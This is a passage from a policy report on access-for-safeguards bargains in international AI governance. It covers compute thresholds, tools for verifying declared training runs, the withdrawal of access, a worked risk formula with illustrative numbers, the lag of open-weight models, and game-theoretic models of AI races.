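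OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Loss tracks ability more closely than compute does, since a better algorithm lowers the loss even if the developer uses no more chips. Kaplan welcomed the idea as a basis for discussion, but noted that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

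Compute is still a reasonable way to decide whom to examine. A bargain could require the recipient to declare every training run above a fairly low compute limit, and then use capability tests to decide which of the resulting models it may release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that inspectors may be able to prove that a country stayed below any given compute limit, but somebody has to establish separately that the limit prevents the harm.

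### Detecting a breach

Baker and colleagues divide detection into two jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that the recipient's declarations about its work on AI chips are accurate, and that it is doing no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The report covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, not smaller users.

Ansari rates 20 tools by how close they are to use. "Near-term" means that a tool still needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

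| Tool | What an inspector would learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | Who rents how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
| Visits to declared data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | Usable now |
| Power metering | Whether a site is very large, and perhaps whether it is training a model | Usable now for finding large sites, near-term for recognising AI work |
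| Location checks based on signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Training records that a verifier can replay | Whether a declared run went as described | Needs research |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations each chip performs | Needs research |

**Usage logs.** Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents, for how many hours, and how much power and network capacity they use, for billing. A company could use these records as a safeguard by verifying the customer's identity, adding up the customer's chip-hours, and raising a warning when the total reached a set fraction of the threshold. It would not have to read the customer's code. Software can also distinguish training from other work by its use of power and the network. Ansari cites an accuracy of 95 per cent across ten types of model, but such software is less accurate when customers try to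 mislead it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that one system using readings from the chips themselves identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy, but that its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest workloads when they were disguised.

A cloud company's records cover only the machines it runs, so an American supplier could not use them to check the chips that G42 and Humain may now buy for themselves. For a developer's own machines, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a database that lists the chip-hours, user, model and data for every job. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. For a company with a million chips, that would be about 60,000 chips.

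**Declared data centres and inspectors.** The recipient would first list its data centres and the serial number of every AI chip in them. Inspectors would count the chips, check them against the list, and install cameras to detect any removals. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

Some proposals would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, a class that includes the leading AI chips. Belfield's plan likewise starts with a register that gives each advanced chip a unique identity, followed by random audits along the chain of owners. A register would miss chips smuggled before it began. It would also miss chips from any factory whose government stayed outside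 the agreement, and China's factories would be the most important gap.

Counting chips does not show how they have been used. If 10,000 H100s can finish a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a month, inspectors who came once a year could find every chip in place and never learn of the run. An inspection schedule that suits a slow nuclear programme would therefore not work here unless cameras, meters or logs covered the time between visits. Frequent visits would also take a lot of staff.

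Chip-location checks work because no signal travels faster than light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. If the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip cannot be more than 150 kilometres away, and timings from several servers narrow the area further. Researchers cited by Ansari estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The H100 chip already contains security hardware that could support the check.

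With such a system, Malaysia's trade ministry could have found out fairly quickly whether Megaspeed's chips had left the country. It would still not have known who was renting them or what for. The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret, which is harder to guarantee when a government physically holds the chip.

A developer could keep records of each training run for a verifier to test. At intervals it would save a copy of the model's weights and a list of the data used since the last copy. It would give the verifier a hash of each copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Later the verifier would choose a stretch of the run, load the copy saved at its start, repeat the training and compare the result with the next copy. The verifier would need to do this on computers that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

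Cryptographers hope to replace the repetition with a mathematical proof that the training went as described. *OVIG* (2026) finds that such proofs are still costly and difficult to use for routine training of large models. *Training Witnesses* (2026) notes that some earlier methods work only on tiny models. It also presents a method intended to prove that a developer did not use particular data. If the method works on frontier models, a recipient could show that it had kept a promise to exclude certain data, for example some virus research, from training.

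Inspectors can use records to confirm only the runs that the recipient declares. To look for undeclared runs, they could account for all of a data centre's computing time. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If verified records explain 7 million, the remaining 200,000 are enough for only about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, too few to train a model near either threshold. Inspectors would not need to know what the remaining work was to rule out such a run.

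Power meters could provide an independent check on those accounts. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues built a detector for that rhythm. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs and raised false alarms 1 per cent of the time when the meter took at least two readings a second.

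They also tested eight ways to disguise a run. The most effective disguise escaped detection over a full day 13 per cent of the time. In small experiments, it required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute for the same result, which is a considerable deterrent. But all the power readings were simulated, and any other load with a similar rhythm also triggers the alarm.

Another approach compares a chip's power use with a library of patterns from the work that an operator has declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that this worked in tests when the library was complete. When the library lacked one kind of declared work, the check could fail without raising more false alarms than before, so inspectors would have had no sign that it had stopped working.

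Outside auditors can examine things that meters don't record, such as whether managers read a worrying test result before releasing a model. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Some companies have begun to admit auditors voluntarily. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

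In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) partly supports her doubt. METR, an independent evaluator, had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A supplier that received a similar report about a recipient's laboratory would have to trust the evaluators without seeing most of their reasons.

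Auditors also need to know that the model they are testing is the one the recipient uses. Secure hardware could confirm this without revealing the weights, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would resist a well-equipped government.

Baker and colleagues also propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, none of which needs new technology. How well these would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those behind it. A supplier is unlikely to receive many reports from a country that jails people for speaking to foreigners.

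Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. By one estimate, chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop counters inside their chips, and it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Counting from the end of 2026, that would be 2032 at the earliest. Until then, a supplier would have to rely mainly on usage records, visits, meters and people. Ansari thinks governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, since no chip can be completely safe from a government that owns it.

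### What a supplier can take back

A supplier can withdraw hosted access at once, but it can withdraw chips only in part and can never recover weights or expertise. It can also reduce hosted access in steps, by slowing the service, closing some accounts or moving the recipient to an older model. These steps are useful because they are believable penalties for small breaches, whereas few suppliers would end an entire relationship over a late report. However, recipients have good reason to want weights and expertise most, then chips, and hosted access least.

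Some engineers have proposed making chips easier to withdraw through offline licensing. Each chip would need a new digital licence from time to time, and without one its performance would fall to 1 per cent of normal, so a sale would work more like a rental. Ansari says such remote controls need more research, and considers the political obstacle even greater than the technical one.

A government that ran its hospitals and tax offices on licensed chips would let a foreign power shut those services down. The IAEA, by contrast, cannot remotely switch off a member's reactor. Some designers would require several governments to approve any shutdown of the chips, but nobody has worked out in detail how that would work.

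A bargain also needs a rule for what happens when the recipient refuses an inspection. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation. An AI agreement could make refusal itself a breach, so that the supplier could respond without first proving that the recipient had broken its other commitments.

### When the recipient can go elsewhere

The supplier's leverage depends on how much better its offer is than the recipient's best alternative. For models, that gap is fairly small. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. Downloadable models are only months behind the frontier in cyber skills, so a government that lost access to the best American models would still have capable AI.

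The Chinese developer cannot take back a downloaded model either, so it would not gain the leverage that the American developer lost, and the recipient would have no safety commitments to anyone.

The recipient would still need chips to run the model, and China's offers are weaker on chips because it probably has few advanced ones to spare. It is unclear how long this will last. The assessments in Ansari's review range from China being "generations behind" in key manufacturing steps to its newest chips approaching recent Western designs. For now, an American threat to withhold chips should carry more weight than a threat to withhold models, even though models are easier to switch off.

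Nuclear suppliers faced the same competition. When the United States stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur power station, France took over.

American companies also compete with one another. OpenAI matched the cyber skills of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model soon after its release, so a company that insisted on inspections could lose the customer to one that did not. Only a government that licenses all the companies can enforce an inspection requirement. But the US government also wants to promote American AI exports. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge it to treat its export programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. A buyer that knows the sale will go ahead regardless has no reason to offer a safety commitment.

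### Whether the supplier keeps its side

A threat to cut off access works only if a recipient that keeps its promises can expect to keep its access. Suppose access is worth $100 million a year to a government, and keeping its safety promise costs $40 million. Inspectors catch three in four breaches, and the supplier cuts off access in four out of five of those cases, so a government that cheats has a 60 per cent chance of losing access. If the supplier never cuts off a government that complies, cheating loses the government an average of $60 million and saves it $40 million, so it does better to keep its promise.

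Now suppose there is an even chance that the supplier will end access anyway, for reasons unrelated to the promise. Half the time, the government would then lose nothing by cheating. The average cost of cheating falls to $30 million, which is less than the cost of keeping the promise, so the government has a reason to cheat even though the inspectors are just as good as before.

An even chance is too pessimistic for most American allies, but they have had reasons to worry. Washington abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule after four months, and its June 2026 order to Anthropic cut off customers who hadn't broken any safety promises. Both decisions may have been defensible, but a recipient would still have learned that it could lose access, or that the rules could change, for reasons it couldn't control.

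Many governments respond to this risk by developing their own systems, often called "sovereign AI". A national system can weaken a supplier's leverage without matching the frontier. In the example above, if a national model can do half the work, losing foreign access costs only $50 million. The average cost of cheating is then $30 million again, even with a completely dependable supplier. Most such systems still run on foreign chips, so they shift a country's dependence from models to hardware. Abu Dhabi hosts American data centres while a government-backed institute develops its own Falcon models.

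Cutting off hardware can also speed up recipients' efforts to do without it. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while very lax ones let buyers evade them. The model concerns rivals such as China, which have the money and engineers to build a chip industry. A small recipient could not do this and would more likely look for another supplier.

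An agreement that binds only the recipient is a poor bargain for it. Countries that import chips already worry about "AI protectionism" and American dominance. They could ask for a list of the grounds on which the supplier may suspend access, a notice period, and a panel that neither side controls to decide whether a breach took place. The supplier would need an exception for emergencies, since it could not wait for a hearing while someone used its model to attack a power grid. It could be allowed to suspend access immediately but required to restore it if the panel did not confirm the breach within, say, 14 days.

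Recipients could also ask the supplier to follow the rules it sets for others. Baker and colleagues observe that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. Countries without nuclear weapons have a similar complaint about the NPT, since the nuclear powers still have theirs. Recipients could start with security, since a government that has to guard shared weights against thieves may reasonably ask how well the supplier guards its own copies. RAND has defined five levels of protection for model weights, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached even the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

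A supplier's promise is more valuable to a recipient that has another source if the supplier breaks it. The IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel for members in good standing whose normal supply fails for political reasons. Several AI companies could offer a similar guarantee by letting a country that lost access to one hosted model, without having broken its promises, switch to another. Switching would be much quicker than shipping uranium. But the replacement would have to come from outside the first supplier's jurisdiction, and in late 2026 the three companies with the strongest public models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all American.

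## When a bargain lowers total risk

To judge whether a deal would lower total risk, a supplier needs to consider what technology the recipient would have without it, as well as how well anyone could check the recipient's promises. A deal can increase risk even if the recipient keeps most of its promises, if it would never have obtained the technology otherwise, but can reduce risk even if the recipient keeps only half of them, if it was going to get the technology anyway.

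### A simple formula

The formula below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It covers one recipient over a fixed period, say two years.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | Chance that the recipient gets a dangerous capability without a deal |
| *u* | Extra chance that the deal adds |
| *h* | Chance of serious harm if the recipient has the capability |
| *c* | Chance that the recipient complies |
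| *s* | Share of the harm that compliance prevents |
| *L* | Risk from leaks to third parties, such as thieves who steal the weights |

Without a deal, the risk is *a* × *h*. With a deal, it is

(*a* + *u*) × *h* × (1 − *c* × *s*) + *L*

Suppose nothing leaks, so *L* is zero. The deal then lowers risk only if (*a* + *u*) × (1 − *c* × *s*) is less than *a*, because *h* appears on both sides and cancels out. Rearranging gives

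*c* × *s* > *u* / (*a* + *u*)

A deal lowers total risk if the share of the harm that the recipient's promises prevent on average is larger than the deal's share of the recipient's total chance of having the capability. If the deal accounts for a quarter of that chance, the promises have to prevent more than a quarter of the harm.

| | Recipient likely to get the capability anyway | Recipient unlikely to get it |
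|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| *u* | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| *h* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *c* × *s* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *c* × *s* needed to lower risk | More than 0.25 | More than 0.8 |
| Risk without a deal | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Risk with a deal, no leaks | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| Risk with a deal and a leak risk of 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.055 |

In both columns, the promises halve the danger from a recipient that has the capability. In the left column, the recipient would probably have had it anyway, so this reduction outweighs the risk added by expanding access. But the net reduction is only 0.02, so a leak risk of 0.03 makes the deal riskier than no deal. In the right column, the deal creates most of the danger that the promises then reduce, and risk rises to two and a half times its original level even without leaks.

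Because *h* cancels, two governments that disagree about how dangerous a capability is could still agree on whether a leak-proof deal would lower total risk. If leaks are possible, they have to weigh the leak risk against the harm avoided, so their disagreement matters again.

Much of the dispute over nuclear aid is about the size of *u*. Fuhrmann's results suggest that peaceful aid raised *u* well above zero, while Miller's suggest that nuclear power had little effect. *u* can also be negative, if a recipient gives up its own programme in exchange for help. A deal that makes *u* negative lowers total risk unless leaks cancel the gain.

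The condition is easiest to meet for the recipients that are hardest to hold to their promises. A country that can get the capability elsewhere loses little if the supplier cuts it off, so *c* will tend to fall as *a* rises. For a nearly self-sufficient recipient, with *a* at 0.9 and *u* at 0.05, promises need to prevent only a little over 5 per cent of the harm. If they prevent 10 per cent, risk falls from 0.09 to 0.0855, but a leak risk of 0.005 would cancel that reduction. Such a deal does little harm, but it doesn't justify much inspection effort.

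### How soon recipients would catch up anyway

For AI, the best public evidence on *a* is the lag between the leading closed models and the leading open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can download and run.

Researchers have measured this lag in several ways. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a similar index from another company. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. AISI and Epoch AI have each measured cyber skills alone, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise Epoch AI's results in *The Epoch Brief*.

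| Source | What it compares | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
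| Mantell and Stewart | Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap between public and private tests suggests that the shorter estimates are somewhat too short, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public tests. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A supplier that offers unreleased models could therefore offer a longer lead than the table shows.

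AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. AISI found that it did about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow cyber tasks, but only as well as one from November 2025 on long attacks against simulated networks. So open-weight models are further behind on the work that most resembles a real intrusion. CAISI, the American testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

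It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber skills fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, but the gap in general ability widened slightly between October 2025 and spring 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

If the cyber lag stays at six or seven months, a downloadable model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear around May or June 2027. For any country with the chips to run it, *a* for that ability would be close to zero over the next three months but close to 1 over two years. This assumes that Chinese developers keep publishing their best weights and that the tighter chip rules do not slow them much.

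A supplier of frontier models offers the recipient a head start of perhaps half a year. It can renew the head start with each new model, which gives the recipient a reason to keep its safety commitments. But few governments would accept permanent inspections of their AI industry just to get each model six months early.

A downloaded model is useful only to someone who can afford to run it, but costs are falling so fast that a supplier cannot expect high prices to keep a new capability in a few hands for long. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of maths, science and games. It fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18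 months later, another OpenAI model could do it for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to under 5-fold a year two years later.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. It estimates that AI companies' posted prices, adjusted for quality, roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens per task. Epoch AI measures the lowest price at which anyone can reach a given level of ability, which is closer to what matters for *a*. But its tests consist of exam questions and games, and a cyberattack that takes millions of tokens may not get cheaper at the same rate.

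Cost is hardly a barrier to a single attack any more. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's test network for a median of $168, which almost anyone could pay. Further price declines would matter more to someone who wanted to attack a thousand networks. The attempt would cost $168,000 at that price, and about $13,000 a year later if prices fell at Epoch AI's rate.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes only harm, but defenders use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

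Recent evidence supports the critic's point about speed. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders benefit from access only if they can also repair their systems quickly. In the right-hand column of the worked example, the deal would leave total risk unchanged if it also prevented 0.015 of risk elsewhere. The recipient might prevent that much by reporting every flaw it found, but would not if it gave the flaws to its spies.

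The formula also ignores harm by the supplier. A bargain that works well leaves many countries dependent on one government or a few companies, which could use that dependence to extract political concessions or to spy. A supplier that counts only what the recipient might do wrong will judge too many deals safe, particularly those that rely on hosted access, which gives the supplier the most power.

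Finally, the formula treats the recipient's situation as fixed, although a deal can change how hard the recipient and its rivals compete. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave safety research with less time, less money and fewer people, and make cooperation on safety harder. A bargain that slowed a race could therefore be worth making even if it looked bad in the formula, and one that brought a new competitor into a race could be a mistake even if it looked good.

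### Trading knowledge for a rival's restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper, uses game theory to study when a leader would share knowledge to keep a rival out of a race. It is the closest thing to a theory of the access-for-safeguards bargain.

Two states compete to develop "transformative AI", a breakthrough that permanently benefits whichever state gets it first and permanently harms the other. One state starts ahead. In each round, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce an AI discovery but can also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery might be the breakthrough, but nobody knows in advance how many it will take. The leader can give the laggard some of its older discoveries, which the laggard can use without risking an accident because the leader has already made the mistakes.

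Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the bargain, both return to racing permanently. No court or inspector enforces the bargain, so it lasts only if each side prefers it to a race.

Whether the deal holds depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one of the paper's numerical examples, it holds only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind.

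| Laggard's distance behind | Would the laggard keep the deal? | Would the leader keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | No, it has a good chance of winning | Yes |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | Yes | No, it expects to win anyway |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary AI discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind either accepts a deal or gives up on its own. If they are worth too much, the two sides make no deal, however large the gap, because each would rather do its own research or keep what it finds.

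Higher stakes can make cooperation easier, because a leader with more to fear from losing the race has more reason to share in exchange for the other side's restraint. In the same example, the leader refuses to share at any distance once the harm from losing falls to a quarter of its original value.

In the model, a leader might share knowledge instead of paying the laggard to stay out of the race, because a deal based on payment can collapse before it begins. If the leader pays, the gap grows with every discovery until the laggard has no hope of catching up and the leader can stop paying. The laggard sees this coming and plans to start racing before it happens. The leader expects that and stops paying sooner still, and this reasoning can repeat until no payment is ever made. Sharing avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard from falling further behind, so its threat to resume the race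 stays believable. In some other cases, however, only payment works.

In Stafford and Trager's model, the deal survives because the laggard could quit and still compete, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promises. That fits poorly with the usual advice about AI bargains, such as O'Keefe's, which is to ensure that a party loses by quitting. Stafford and Trager mention hosted access only in passing, as another way to compensate a laggard without sharing knowledge. It would probably have the same weakness as payment, since a supplier far enough ahead could switch it off without fearing a race. O'Keefe's advice suits a small recipient that was never going to race, but a serious rival would want something it could keep if the deal ended.

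The bargain can hold without perfect monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret and is caught only if it has an accident or openly uses its discoveries. The bargain still holds in some cases, for instance if the breakthrough is probably far off or accidents would be very harmful. In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This can also work, but bad luck can make the deal fail, because the laggard cannot tell a leader that has found nothing new from one that is cheating. Stafford and Trager still expect that real agreements will often need some way to detect large-scale cheating.

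The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been used as an example of such a bargain. The superpowers' first draft dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. Countries without the bomb, several of which American intelligence had judged capable of building one within a decade, refused to accept this without something in return. The final treaty of 1968 promised them peaceful nuclear technology. On this reading, these countries were close enough to the bomb to be worth bargaining with, but far enough from it to accept the deal. The historian Dane Swango disputes this reading. He argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping members when it backed the treaty, and notes that it also shared nuclear technology with some non-members.

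The model's most doubtful assumption for AI is that it is safe to share knowledge with the laggard. The model leaves out theft and the possibility that the laggard uses an older discovery to attack a third country. In the formula, *L* is therefore zero, and the promise covers the only capability that matters. The leader also keeps the breakthrough for itself, so the bargain prevents a race by settling in advance who will dominate. Stafford and Trager consider only the welfare of the two states, and accept that a complete ban might be better for humanity if a technology is dangerous enough.

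### When helping a rival backfires

A supplier may also help a rival without getting a promise in return, by publishing research or failing to stop a leak. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this case. Two states again race, but each now chooses when to deploy a risky technology and which version to use. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states and is always even worse than losing. A state can also wait until it understands the technology better, but its rival may then deploy first.

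How bad it is to lose the race depends on the enmity between competitors. Britain would not take great risks to stop the United States from getting a new weapon first, but Russia might. In the model, higher enmity never makes the race safer and often makes it more dangerous.

| Laggard's position | What the laggard does | Effect on risk if it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity is moderate | Waits | Risk rises, because both states now deploy |
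| Enmity is high, but its technology is too weak to win | Waits | Risk rises |
| Enmity is high, and its technology has a fair chance of winning | Deploys before it is ready | Risk falls, because it can compete with a safer version |

The most dangerous rival is therefore one that is behind and desperate but still able to win. Helping it catch up can make everyone safer. But if a rival is too far behind to win, the same help might only bring it into that dangerous position, so partial help could be worse than either full help or none. A supplier may run this risk if it offers a hostile state models a generation behind its best.

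*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. This pattern matches the model's description of a frustrated laggard, although the players were not governments and nobody risked a real disaster.

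Stafford and colleagues also quantify how safer technology could encourage recklessness. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states hold back if the most powerful version they can build has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time they use it. Below about 17 per cent, both always use it. A safety method that cut the danger from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would then reduce the risk, because both states would already be using the technology at every opportunity.

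It can be better to hold back a partial safety method until it is good enough to make a large difference. The case for sharing it immediately is strongest between bitter enemies, because they may already be using their most dangerous technology. The American decision to give the Soviet Union designs for nuclear locks is consistent with this, since both countries had already deployed thousands of weapons.

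Neither model includes a way to convert its gaps into months. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best publicly available American model, but nobody knows whether that makes China too close to bargain with or puts it at the right distance. There are also more than two competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that their main results hold with more players, but a leader that secured one laggard's restraint would still have to deal with the others.

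They are cautious about using their results to decide whom to help. An outside country that wanted to make a race safer could help the laggard catch up or help the leader pull away, but either choice could be dangerous if the country misjudged how capable the laggard was. Reducing enmity is safer in their model because it never increases the risk of disaster, however capable each side is.
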